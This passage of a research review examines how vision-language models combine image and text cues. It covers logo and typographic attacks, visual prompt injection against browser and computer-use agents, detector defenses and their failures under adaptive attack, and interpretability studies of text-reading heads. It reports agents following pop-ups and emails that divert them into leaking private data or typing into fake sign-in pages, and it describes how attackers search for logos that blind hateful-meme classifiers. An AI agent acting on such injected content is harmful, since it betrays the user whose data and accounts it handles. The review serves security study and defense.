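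For example, an image might indicate a position of 0.60 with a typical error of 0.10, while a sentence gives 0.50 with a typical error of 0.05. Then 1/σ² is 100 for the image and 400 for the text, so the image gets a weight of 100/500, or 0.2. The best estimate is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.52. The same formula can be used to calculate a model's weights from its answer. If a model answers 0.51, its answer is a tenth of the way from the text's value to the image's, so it has given the image a weight of 0.1.

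In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) used this method on six open vision-language models. Each model estimated where a marker lay on a ruled line. The image showed the marker as a blob, which they made wider and noisier to reduce its reliability. A sentence gave the position either exactly or as a range, and a wider range made the sentence less reliable. To find the ideal weights for each model, Xie and Alanwar measured its errors with the image alone and with the sentence alone. They then made the two cues disagree slightly.

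All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, as the ideal observer would, but they didn't adjust enough. Their average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49 across models, while the ideal ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. When the ideal weight rose, the models' weight rose only 0.11 to 0.82 times as much. These figures are calculated as if every position in the stated range were equally likely. If the sentence's errors follow a bell curve instead, two of the models come very close to the ideal.

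The averages also don't show how the models reached their answers. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. So an average image weight of 0.3 often means that a model ignored the picture and copied the text in most trials, and used the picture in the others, without combining the two.

The models sometimes relied too much on the image. With a clean image and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70, which was above the ideal. But when Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, which made positions much harder to judge, five models gave the image too little weight (0.07 or less, where the ideal was up to 0.20).

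In a second experiment, Xie and Alanwar recolored objects in photographs, making a banana purple, for example, and asked about the color of "the banana" or of "the object". On clear images, the models reported the color in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. Using the word "banana", which suggests yellow, or naming another object lowered the probability of that answer by only 0.04 to 0.09. As the researchers removed color from the photo, the word's relative influence grew in five of the six models. The word may have had less effect than the sentence about the marker because it only hinted at a wrong answer, while the sentence stated one.

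### Watermarks as accidental shortcuts

A mark can mislead a model even if nobody intended it to. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of labeled photographs, pictures of cartons often carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that image classifiers had learned to associate the watermark with cartons, as Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) recount in *SLANT*. The classifiers could then mislabel a picture of something else as a carton if it had Chinese characters on it. The problem affected models from ResNet-50, an older classifier that learned only from labeled images, to CLIP. Bykov and colleagues later found similar effects for writing in Arabic, Latin and Hindi.

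Models don't learn every such shortcut. Xie and Alanwar trained a robot-control model on images in which a colored square in the corner always identified the task. They then tested it with written instructions that contradicted the square. The model followed the written instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a model trained without the squares. The instructions had already identified the task during training, so the square added no information. A watermark is more useful to an image classifier, which has only the picture to work from.

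### Logos that hide hateful memes

Li and colleagues found the carton watermark by hand. SLANT (Spurious Logo ANalysis Toolkit) mostly automates the search for misleading logos. Qraitem and colleagues first used CLIP to compare the images in Conceptual 12M, a web collection, with descriptions of logos, and kept the 1% that matched best. This gave them about 87,000 images, of which around 98% were logos.

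They then chose an answer, such as "harmless", pasted each logo into a corner of the test images and counted how often a classifier gave that answer. They kept the 50 logos with the strongest effect and removed any that depicted the answer, such as a drawing of a traffic light for "traffic light", because a classifier could reasonably give that answer after seeing the drawing.

The researchers tested the logos for "harmless" on three hateful-meme detectors built on CLIP. All three became less accurate as the researchers added logos, up to four per meme. Two of them fell toward 50% accuracy, the level of random guessing, and caught almost no hateful memes. The logos, one of which was Motorola's, had no obvious connection with harmlessness. These detectors compare a score with a fixed threshold, so a logo can change the result without hiding the hateful content if it moves the score across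 the threshold.

Logos picked at random from the same bank had little effect on any task. An ordinary logo on a meme is therefore probably harmless, and the danger comes from people who search for the few harmful ones. They only need to be able to submit images and see the model's answers, without knowing how the model works.

Some of the associations are easier to explain. Apple's logo made CLIP more likely to identify an iPod, and red and green logos made it more likely to identify a traffic light. CLIP also tended to call a person greedy when a photo of their face had an Adidas logo on it. As the number of selected logos grew, CLIP chose the negative word in pairs such as "greedy" and "generous" almost every time, and the effect carried over to LLaVA. But the test forced the models to choose, and a face doesn't show whether someone is greedy, so even a weak association could decide the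 answer.

### Unrelated text and symbols

*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to logos without writing, logos with writing, and text that doesn't spell out the wrong answer. The models had to judge a person's gender or age, say whether someone was smiling, name an aircraft or identify the country in a photo. Marks that led models to answer "Japan" included red and white designs like the country's flag. For "senior", they included medical symbols and the misspelling "senors". A filter that checks only for the exact answer options would miss all of these.

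A pasted mark can also cause an error by covering something important. To rule this out, the researchers covered the same spot with a plain patch and kept only the images that the model still classified correctly. The attack success rate is the share of these images for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer when the mark replaced the patch. The researchers measured this rate on different images from the ones they had used to find the marks.

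Each mark was only a tenth of the image's size, but success rates reached 90% for a single kind of mark and nearly 100% when the researchers combined text with a logo. Text worked best, followed by logos with writing and then logos without it. This suggests that words accounted for much of the effect, though shapes and colors could mislead the models too. The researchers chose the most effective marks from tens of thousands, so these figures apply to a determined attacker, not to the average logo on a web page.

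Larger image encoders were more vulnerable to text, probably because they read better. Westerhoff and colleagues found no link between size and vulnerability, but they used random words, whereas these attackers could choose the text that worked best on each model. LLaVA was moderately less vulnerable than CLIP. The experiments didn't include leading commercial models, but SCAM suggests they would be less vulnerable, at least with everyday objects.

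Marks that Qraitem and colleagues found using one model also worked on others, with up to 90% effectiveness. Their effectiveness dropped most on SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP but trained with a different objective, though many still worked. An attacker could therefore look for effective marks on a free, open model and then use them against a system they could not test.

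## When does a visual cue become an instruction?

A visual cue becomes an instruction when a model acts on it. If a chatbot treats a forged news page as real, its user gets a wrong answer but can still check it, whereas an agent that treats a forged sign-in box as real may type in a password before anyone looks. In visual prompt injection, an attacker places content in an image or on a screen, and a model acts on that content as if its user had asked for it. Unlike a typographic attack, this doesn't depend on a misreading, so an agent can read a pop-up correctly and still do what the attacker wants.

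### How an agent chooses its next action

A screen-using agent is a vision-language model connected to software that clicks, types and scrolls for it. The software takes a screenshot, the model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the cycle repeats. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, write each choice as:

aₜ = π(p, hₜ, xₜ)

Here π is the model, p is the prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, hₜ is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, and xₜ is the current screenshot. The model describes the action aₜ in words, such as "click the search button", and the software turns it into a click at a particular spot.

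*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computer-use agents, which see only the screenshot and predict where to click, from browser-use agents, which also get a numbered list of the page's buttons, links and fields.

In both kinds, the user's request and the words on the page reach the language model in one sequence, with no separate channel for each. Training can teach the model to favor the user's request, but this is only a learned tendency, and databases have a stricter protection. A program can send a database a command and a stranger's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

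An agent can't ignore every request on the screen. To book a hotel, it has to fill in a form's date fields, dismiss a cookie notice and press "Continue", even though its user mentioned none of these steps. For each request, the agent must judge whether complying would serve the user's goal.

### Changing a belief and changing an action

A newspaper's masthead can change what a model concludes about a page without leading it to act. A pop-up that orders an agent to upload a private file is meant to change what the agent does, regardless of what it concludes about the page. A familiar-looking security check or sign-in box can change both. It looks like a step the website requires, and if it were, clicking the button would be the right way to continue the user's task. An attacker can therefore divert an agent that is still working on that task.

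Even on a genuine page, a box may come from someone other than the site's owner, since websites rent out advertising space and show messages from strangers. A real sign-in box and a fake one can also look identical in a screenshot and differ only in where the button leads.

### Explicit instructions: VPI-Bench

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with 306 cases on imitations of five platforms. The attacker's instructions appeared in pop-ups on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, in chat messages on Messenger, and in emails. In each case the user asked for something harmless, such as buying cheap glasses, while the page contained an explicit instruction to do something else, such as sending private information to a stranger.

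For an attack to succeed, the agent had to complete the attacker's task, and a click on the pop-up wasn't enough. Three language models read the record of the agent's actions and voted on whether it had attempted the task and whether it had completed it. When the researchers compared these votes with human judgements, they matched in 98% of cases for attempts and 95% for completion. These are some of the success rates:

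| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 4% | 12% | 0% | 51% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 32% | 37% | 17% | 46% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser use | 100% | 98% | 97% | 17% | 37% |
| GPT-5, browser use | 97% | 84% | 97% | 77% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser use | 97% | 84% | 84% | 73% | 47% |

The highest rate was 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser-use agents. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to protections that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, builds into its computer-use system. Their results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which they tested as both kinds of agent, support this only in part. The computer-use version did much better against pop-ups, but worse on Messenger and no better on email. The two kinds of agent also faced different cases, because the computer-use agents could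 open files and run commands on the user's machine. Many of their cases required this.

Some attacks failed only because the agent wasn't capable enough to carry them out. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task in 95% of the BBC cases but completed it in 49%. As agents become more capable, more of these attacks will succeed unless agents also get better at refusing.

The user's own request made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user had asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between replying and the attacker's task, which both involve sending messages. Another possible reason is that a user who asks for replies has, to some extent, asked the agent to act on the emails' contents.

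Adding a warning to the agents' standing instructions lowered the success rate for some combinations of model and platform and raised it for others.

### Detecting an injection from the screenshot

A separate program can check each screenshot before the agent acts on it. Du and colleagues built one called SnapGuard, which looks for two signs of an attack. One is an unusually plain image. SnapGuard measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, a quantity called the gradient (g), and calculates how much it varies across the screenshot:

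φ = average of g² − (average of g)²

An ordinary web page, full of text and pictures, has a high φ. Two harmless examples scored about 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. Du and colleagues flag images that score below 4,450, a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless images.

The other sign is wording that requests an action. SnapGuard extracts the text from the screenshot twice, the second time with the nearly white areas inverted to bring out faint writing. It then searches this text for requests to click, give a password, follow a link or disregard earlier instructions.

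In a test on 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless images, SnapGuard detected an average of 66% of attacks and raised false alarms on 9% of the harmless ones. It caught just over 80% of the attacks from VPI-Bench but only 13% of those that subtly altered pictures within a screenshot. When GPT-4o was asked to find attacks in the same images, it caught 55% and raised no false alarms. But it took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 for SnapGuard.

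The 9% average combines a 4% rate for single images with a 14% rate for full screenshots, which are what an agent sees. If errors were independent across screenshots, an agent that took 20 screenshots during a harmless task would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Pop-ups that look harmless

SnapGuard's text search, like many other defenses, depends on the attacker's wording. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the wording looks innocent. They wrote six pop-ups on three themes, with two for each theme:

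- human verification, in which the user must pass a check to keep browsing;
- sign-in, because a session has expired or to see saved searches;
- permission requests, to allow notifications or add a browser extension.

The pop-ups appeared over screenshots of ten real websites. Each button led to a file download, a fake sign-in page or a fake permission page, and the screenshot never showed the address behind the button. The agents had ordinary tasks, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television at Walmart.

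The researchers recorded whether the agent reached the attacker's page and interacted with it, and whether the attack achieved its aim, which they call compromise. An agent was compromised if it requested the file, typed something into the sign-in page or granted the permission. Any typed text counted, even if it revealed no real password.

They tested a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with 10 defenses as a computer-use agent and 11 as a browser-use agent. In the fixed attack, the pop-ups stayed the same. In the adaptive attack, another copy of the model knew how the defense worked and could revise the pop-up's text and some of its appearance over up to ten rounds. The table shows compromise rates for a selection of the defenses:

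| Defense | Browser use: fixed | Browser use: adaptive | Computer use: fixed | Computer use: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | – | 92% | – |
| WARD-2B (a model that classifies pages as safe or malicious) | 87% | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| SnapGuard | 16% | 81% | 24% | 78% |
| DeAction (a model that checks each action against the user's task) | 70% | 74% | 61% | 88% |
| Warning from VPI-Bench | 89% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
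| Examples of cautious reasoning in the prompt | 91% | 95% | 37% | 70% |

Most defenses made almost no difference even against the fixed attack, and three detectors not shown in the table never raised an alarm. Against adaptive attackers, the average compromise rate across all the defenses was 92% for both kinds of agent. With some defenses, the rate was higher than with no defense at all, so the attackers' revisions must have made the pop-ups more convincing to the agent as well as harder to detect.

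SnapGuard did best against the fixed pop-ups, but this was mainly because the images were plain. The test's browser screenshots had uniform borders that pushed most attack pages below the threshold, and its bare sign-in and permission pages also set off alarms. An attacker can easily make a page look busier. SnapGuard raised no false alarms in 120 runs on harmless pages, but those pages were either clean or had a cookie banner. None was a genuine sign-in page, which can be as plain as a fake one.

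### What the harmless wording tests

A detector can catch an explicit instruction to upload a private file from the words alone, because the request is suspicious in itself. Real websites ask users to sign in all the time, so the harmless-looking pop-ups test whether a defense can recognize a deceptive request that is worded like a legitimate one.

A defense can stop every explicit attack in a test and still provide little protection against ordinary-looking ones. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same defenses on the explicit pop-ups from VPI-Bench, WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each reduced compromise of the browser-use agent from 35% to zero. But two versions of WARD let through 87% and 89% of the fixed harmless-looking pop-ups, and DeAction let through 70%.

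Training a detector on the new pop-ups caused many false alarms. After the researchers trained WARD-2B on their attack pages, it blocked every fixed attack. But when they replaced the pop-ups' text with legitimate notices and removed the malicious links, it still flagged 77% of them for the browser-use agent and 39% for the computer-use agent, compared with 1% before the training. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. This is hard to avoid when a detector receives only the screenshot, because if a real box and a fake one look identical, it must block both or neither.

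DeAction has a similar drawback. It raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent, though in only 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues ran it with a small model instead of the original.

The pop-ups that worked on Qwen3-VL-8B also worked on two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, with average compromise rates between 84% and 95%. The study didn't test any leading commercial models or show people the same pages. Many people would probably click on a routine security check too, so a high rate doesn't by itself show that agents are more trusting than their users.

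The experiment also can't show how much branding contributes. Each pop-up had a title, a short text and a button, and appeared over a real website's page. The researchers didn't compare versions with and without a security company's logo, or test the same pop-up on a page without the website's branding.

### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Recent tests of leading models found much lower success rates, but the figures depend heavily on what the testers count. Anthropic publishes many of these figures in its system cards, the test reports that accompany its new models. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a single attempt on an agent using a graphical interface without added safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts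 failed.

If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker's chance of at least one success would have reached 86% after ten attempts. The actual rate was below 86% even after 200 attempts, so some of the test scenarios must have been much easier to attack than others, which a single average doesn't show.

Safeguards outside the model can also greatly reduce the success rate of prompt injections. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures, gives a rate of 80.4% for Opus 4.6 as a browser agent without safeguards and 7.4% with them. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 0.7% without safeguards and zero with them.

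Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1 covers Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2. It includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which used 1,804 attacks from public competitions in 37 scenarios. The attacks tried to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making unintended payments. These were the chances that an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts:

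| Model and task | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, all tasks | 1.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, computer use through a graphical interface | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, all tasks | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, all tasks (best result from another company) | 9.2% |

For most other companies' models, the rate was between 24% and 53%, though the test conditions differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection but with Anthropic's general safety filters, which sometimes passed a request to an older model. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra protection.

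Even results for the same model are hard to compare between cards. The Decoder reported 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of Gray Swan's test. The September card reports 4.8% for it on a test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The Decoder also reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were chosen at random, a true success rate of up to about 2% would be compatible with that result, but real attackers don't choose at random.

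Gray Swan's test reuses attacks that worked on several other models, and Anthropic warns that such fixed collections can give a false sense of security. Anthropic also runs tests in which attackers refine their methods against coding and computer-use agents. But the browser-agent tests in the September card used attacks developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't show how well an attacker could do by adapting to the new model.

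Zhang and colleagues used much smaller models, attacks tailored to each defense, and requests that a legitimate website might make, so the gap between 1% and 92% doesn't show how much safer leading models are. No published result seems to show how often the study's harmless-looking pop-ups deceive a leading commercial model.

### Limiting what an agent can do

In some Anthropic products, an attacker has to get past two kinds of protection. One program inspects incoming content for injected instructions, and another blocks potentially dangerous actions before they take effect.

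A check on actions could use information that the screenshot lacks, such as the address behind a button. DeAction had only the screenshot, the user's task, a summary of earlier steps and the proposed action. The address would distinguish two buttons that look the same but lead to different addresses, though it wouldn't settle every case, because many genuine websites send people to another company's page to sign in.

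Cao and colleagues also recommend restricting an agent's access to files, commands and outside connections, and having the operating system apply stricter rules to its actions than to a person's. These limits work no matter how convincing a pop-up looks. An agent with no access to a password can't reveal it, and one mistaken click by the agent can't start a download that needs the user's approval.

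But such limits also make agents less useful. An agent that can't sign in can't manage its user's bookings, and one that asks for approval at every step saves little time. Users who get many requests may also start approving them without reading them, and the look of the pop-up could then mislead the user instead of the agent.

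## What happens inside the model when it sees a logo or a word?

Vision-language models often report a logo's name as visible text, even when the logo contains no writing. A few attention heads in CLIP's image encoder detect written words. In the model that Liao and Cao studied most closely, an outlet's reputation starts to affect the answer about two-thirds of the way through the language model's layers. Researchers need access to a model's internal values to study these processes, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

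### Brand names that are not written in the logo

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, tested whether models can tell a brand's symbol from its written name. They sorted logos from LogoDet-3K, a public collection, into wordless symbols, pure lettering and mixtures of both. Each test used between 50 and 200 logos. The table shows how often four models reported text on a wordless logo, and how often they read pure lettering exactly:

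| Model | Reported text on a wordless logo | Read pure lettering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 52.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.3% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.6% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 66.1% | 99.5% |

When shown McDonald's golden arches without any letters, the models answered "McDonald's" and often insisted that the word was visible. Poor reading can't explain these errors, because the models read real lettering almost perfectly. The errors continued when the prompt asked only for text that the model could visually read, so the models weren't just treating a question about what the logo says as a request for the brand's name.

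The logo's main color had no clear effect on errors. Error rates were 2 to 4 points higher for circular logos than for irregular ones, possibly because many famous car badges are round, but with so few logos the difference could be chance. Li and colleagues also assembled 60 especially hard logos. They describe this set as stylized lettering in one place and as wordless symbols in another, so its results are difficult to interpret.

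They suspected the projector, which connects the image encoder to the language model. Captions often name the brand in a picture, so training could teach the projector to give a logo much the same vector as the brand's written name. To test this in LLaVA, they averaged the projector's output over all the image tokens and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the model would report text on a wordless logo:

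P(reports text) = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the averaged vector, w holds one weight for each number in z, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. The researchers picked the 32 numbers with the largest weights, out of several thousand, and set them to zero in every image token. This reduced errors on wordless logos by 29.6 percentage points and accuracy on pure lettering by 3.2 points. Setting 32 randomly chosen numbers to zero changed each result by less than a point.

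The 32 numbers clearly matter, but this doesn't prove that the projector creates the false text. They may just carry the brand's identity from the image encoder, in which case removing them would stop the model from recognizing the logo. Li and colleagues don't report whether LLaVA could still name the brand when asked, and they say that their test is not a full causal proof.

### Altered logos

A model that quickly associates a logo with a brand may miss details that would expose a fake. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to alter the logos of three car makers and two shoe brands, for example by giving Adidas a fourth stripe. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to count the stripes, circles or other parts.

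All five models counted correctly on every unaltered picture. Their average accuracy on altered logos was 17.57% for shoes and 0.44% for cars. Vo and colleagues suggest the car logos were harder because they took up less of the picture.

The test also included altered animals, flags, game boards and other images. Across the whole test, about 76% of the models' answers matched the familiar version, so poor counting alone doesn't explain the errors. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. Telling the models to rely only on the image barely helped. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

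To find where the missing detail gets lost, Vo and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal values. If the probe succeeds, those values contain the information. Probes on the image encoders predicted the number of legs on an animal with 95.26% accuracy, although the complete models counted the legs of altered animals correctly only 2% of the time. The encoders had therefore recorded the extra leg, but the rest of the model did not use it. The probe tested only legs, so an encoder might still lose the details of a small badge on a car.

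GPT-5 and Grok-4 made similar errors, but all these models date from 2025. If current models still have this weakness, they could miss a small but plainly visible error in the masthead of a forged page.

### The attention heads that carry text in CLIP

Information about written words appears in the late layers of CLIP's image encoder. The encoder divides a picture into patches and adds an extra vector, the class token, which gathers a summary of the whole picture layer by layer. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote a wrong label on photographs of 100 kinds of object. At each layer, they trained one linear probe on the class token to predict the object and another to predict the written word.

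The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, then improved sharply in the second half of the network, to more than 99% accuracy at the last layer. Encoders of every size tested showed this pattern.

Hufe and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the picture went to the patches with text. In the smallest encoder, a few heads, all in the second half of the encoder, scored far above the rest. The word probe's accuracy began to rise quickly only after the layers that contained these heads.

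Attention alone doesn't show that a head affects the result, so the researchers also changed what the heads attended to. When they made the selected heads attend less to the picture and more to the class token itself, written words had less influence on CLIP's answer. The opposite change gave the words more influence. For a picture of a firearm with the word "banana" on it, redirecting the heads' attention raised the probability of "firearm" from 3.2% to 75.4%. The selected heads made up 4.5% to 10.1% of all heads, depending on the encoder.

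The highest-scoring head in the smallest encoder also responded to ordinary photographs with watermarks or copyright tags, so a photo agency's watermark can activate the same head as an attacker's false label.

### Finding text heads without labeled pictures

The Dyslexify method needs images with object labels because it adds heads to its selection one at a time and checks how well CLIP still classifies objects. It also ranks heads by where they attend, which doesn't show what information they pass on. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, examined each head's output instead. They trained a network to represent each output using a few features from a large set, hoping each feature would have a recognizable meaning.

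They then scored the features in two ways:

- The Clarity Score measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to one another, according to CLIP. A feature for Siamese cats responds to pictures that look alike and gets a high score. A feature for writing responds to unrelated pictures that happen to contain text and gets a low one.
- The Text Attribution Score uses pictures with text added in a known place. It measures how much a feature's activity would grow if the head paid more attention to that text.

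A head's score is the average over its features. The two scores rely on different evidence but largely agreed on which late-layer heads carry information about text. This supports Hufe and colleagues' finding that a minority of heads in the later layers carry most of that information. When Liu and colleagues switched off the heads with low Clarity Scores, all five CLIP encoders became better at recognizing objects with misleading labels. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers made three of the five worse on average.

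The heads respond to the look of writing, whether or not it can be read. Replacing the words with scrambled characters produced nearly the same ranking of heads in the smaller encoder (a correlation of 0.98) and a similar ranking in the larger one (0.79). In the smaller encoder, even a blank border identified many of the important heads, so some of its "text" heads may also respond to borders.

The Clarity Score becomes unreliable when the same few words appear on many of the pictures, because CLIP then represents those pictures similarly. This could happen in a collection full of one newspaper's front pages.

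It is unclear how much these heads matter in a complete vision-language model. Hufe and colleagues warn that such models also use the vectors for individual patches, so text can reach the language model without passing through the class token. Liu and colleagues switched off the heads their method selected in the image encoders of three model families. This improved answers about pictures with misleading text by only around one percentage point in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, and had no effect in InternVL3.5. Switching off the selected heads rather than random ones made a difference mainly on the hardest questions.

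### How the language model puts an image into words

The language model has its own attention heads for reading text in images. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, placed random English words on photographs and had four vision-language models transcribe them. They looked for heads whose output already pointed to the right word just before the model gave it. Most were in the late layers. When they replaced the output of the top 10% of heads with its average value, the models could no longer transcribe the words.

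These heads can also produce words for things other than writing. When Feucht and colleagues redirected them to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B produced the word "feathers". This could help explain why a model asked to read a wordless logo gives the brand's name, though the experiments didn't include logos.

Feucht and colleagues also combined the heads' weights into a tool that translates image tokens into words. It produced recognizable words, such as "cloud" for a patch of cloud, even from tokens that the language model's first layer had not yet processed. Pictures can therefore already be associated with words when they leave the projector, as Li and colleagues suspected for logos.

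Researchers disagree about how specialized the reading heads are. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, proposed that these heads are separate from the ones that copy words from a written prompt. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found that the two groups overlap in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. If the groups overlap, a headline in a screenshot may influence the answer in partly the same way as one pasted as text.

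### Why a simple probe was misleading

Liao and Cao looked for the point at which an outlet's reputation affects the model's judgement. They worked mainly with a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language model has 28 layers. They studied the vector at the last position in the sequence, which the model uses to compute its "Yes" or "No".

The first experiment used a linear probe to separate the four reputable outlets from the four tabloids. The probe was right every time, at every layer, including the first. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model classifies outlets by credibility almost before it has processed anything.

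But a probe can separate eight outlets without any information about credibility, by learning which name belongs in which group. To test this, Liao and Cao assigned the outlets to two groups at random and trained new probes to predict the random labels. These probes were right 64% of the time on average, so they could partly learn an arbitrary grouping. The original probe could also have relied on page layout, which differed between its two groups.

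The researchers then trained a probe to predict the model's own numerical credibility score instead of a group. They trained it on seven outlets and tested it on the eighth, so memorizing names couldn't help. The probe worked best at layer 19, where it explained 79% of the variation in the scores. The information is therefore present at that layer, but the model may not use it.

### Activation patching

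Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy internal values from one run into the other, and see how far the answer moves. Liao and Cao used pages from the Daily Mail and the National Enquirer with the same article and layout, so only the outlet's name differed. At one layer at a time, they copied the last position's vector from the Daily Mail run into the National Enquirer run. They measured the effect as:

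transfer = (patched score − Enquirer score) / (Daily Mail score − Enquirer score)

A transfer of 0 means that the copied values made no difference. A transfer of 1 means that the National Enquirer page now scores the same as the Daily Mail page. The average scores for the two outlets were −4.59 and +1.48, a gap of 6.07. A transfer of 0.37 therefore raises the National Enquirer's score by about 2.25, to −2.34. Applying the same calculation to the other layers gives these approximate scores:

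| Layer | Transfer | National Enquirer's score after patching |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.03 | −4.41 |
| 18 | 0.05 | −4.29 |
| 19 | 0.37 | −2.34 |
| 20 | 0.54 | −1.31 |
| 21 | 0.85 | +0.57 |
| 24 | 0.90 | +0.87 |
| 28 | 1.00 | +1.48 |

Copying the vector had almost no effect before layer 19, but by layer 21 it changed the model's answer from "No" to "Yes". This sudden rise in transfer is more informative than the transfer of 1 at layer 28, which is expected because the model computes its answer directly from that layer's vector.

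Liao and Cao conclude that the model forms its credibility judgement in these layers. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the outlet's influence reaches the last position there. The model might compute the outlet's reputation in earlier layers, at the positions that represent the masthead, and pass the result on later. Patching those positions as well would help settle this.

Liao and Cao repeated the experiment on InternVL3-8B, which is from a different model family. Its transfer was zero at 57% of the way through the layers, 0.48 at 64% and 0.53 at 68%. Layer 19 of 28 is also 68% of the way through, so the rise happens at a similar relative depth, though perhaps slightly earlier. Both models' language models started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, so Liao and Cao overstate the families' independence when they describe them as independently trained. The agreement may come from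 this shared origin, so it is weak evidence that other models work the same way.

### One route for the outlet and the evidence

An outlet's name could outweigh the sourcing inside the model in two ways. The name might influence the answer through its own pathway, or both might act through the same pathway, with the name having a stronger effect.

To find out, Liao and Cao patched two kinds of page pairs. In one, the article stayed the same and the outlet changed. In the other, the outlet stayed the same and the sourcing changed. These were the transfers:

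| Layer | Outlet changed | Sourcing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 19 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 21 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The effects of the outlet and the sourcing reach the last position at the same layers and in nearly identical proportions, but changing the outlet moved the score by 10.4 log-odds, while changing the sourcing moved it by 3.6. Liao and Cao conclude that both effects use one shared route, and that the outlet outweighs the sourcing because its signal is larger. The 10.4 probably reflects an extreme pair of outlets, because the average gap between reputable outlets and tabloids was only 5.83.

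The matching numbers make it less likely that the outlet has a privileged route, but they don't prove that the outlet and the sourcing share a route. Patching replaces the whole vector, so the two could occupy different parts of it and still produce the same transfers. The table also shows a transfer of 0.46 at layer 18, where the first experiment found 0.05. The starting layer therefore depends on which pages the researchers compare, and "layers 19 to 21" is only approximate.

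### Features for high and low credibility

Liao and Cao next tried to find out what the vector at layer 20 contains. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a vector from a small number of features. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, write the result as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + …

Here x is the original vector, b is a constant vector, each n is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Most f values are zero for any given input. In Liao and Cao's autoencoder, the vector had 3,584 numbers and the dictionary had 28,672 features, of which at most 32 were active at once.

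One feature was active mainly for The New York Times, Reuters and the BBC. Another was active mainly for the National Enquirer, The Sun and the Daily Mirror. These are correlations, so the researchers tested the features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the vector while the model runs:

| Page | Feature added | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Low credibility | +6.25 | +2.62 | −3.63 |
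| National Enquirer | High credibility | −4.81 | −3.19 | +1.62 |

Smaller doses had smaller effects in the same directions. Both features therefore influence the score, but even the largest dose tested changed neither answer. With "Yes" and "No" as the only options, the probability of "Yes" was still 93% for The New York Times and 4% for the National Enquirer.

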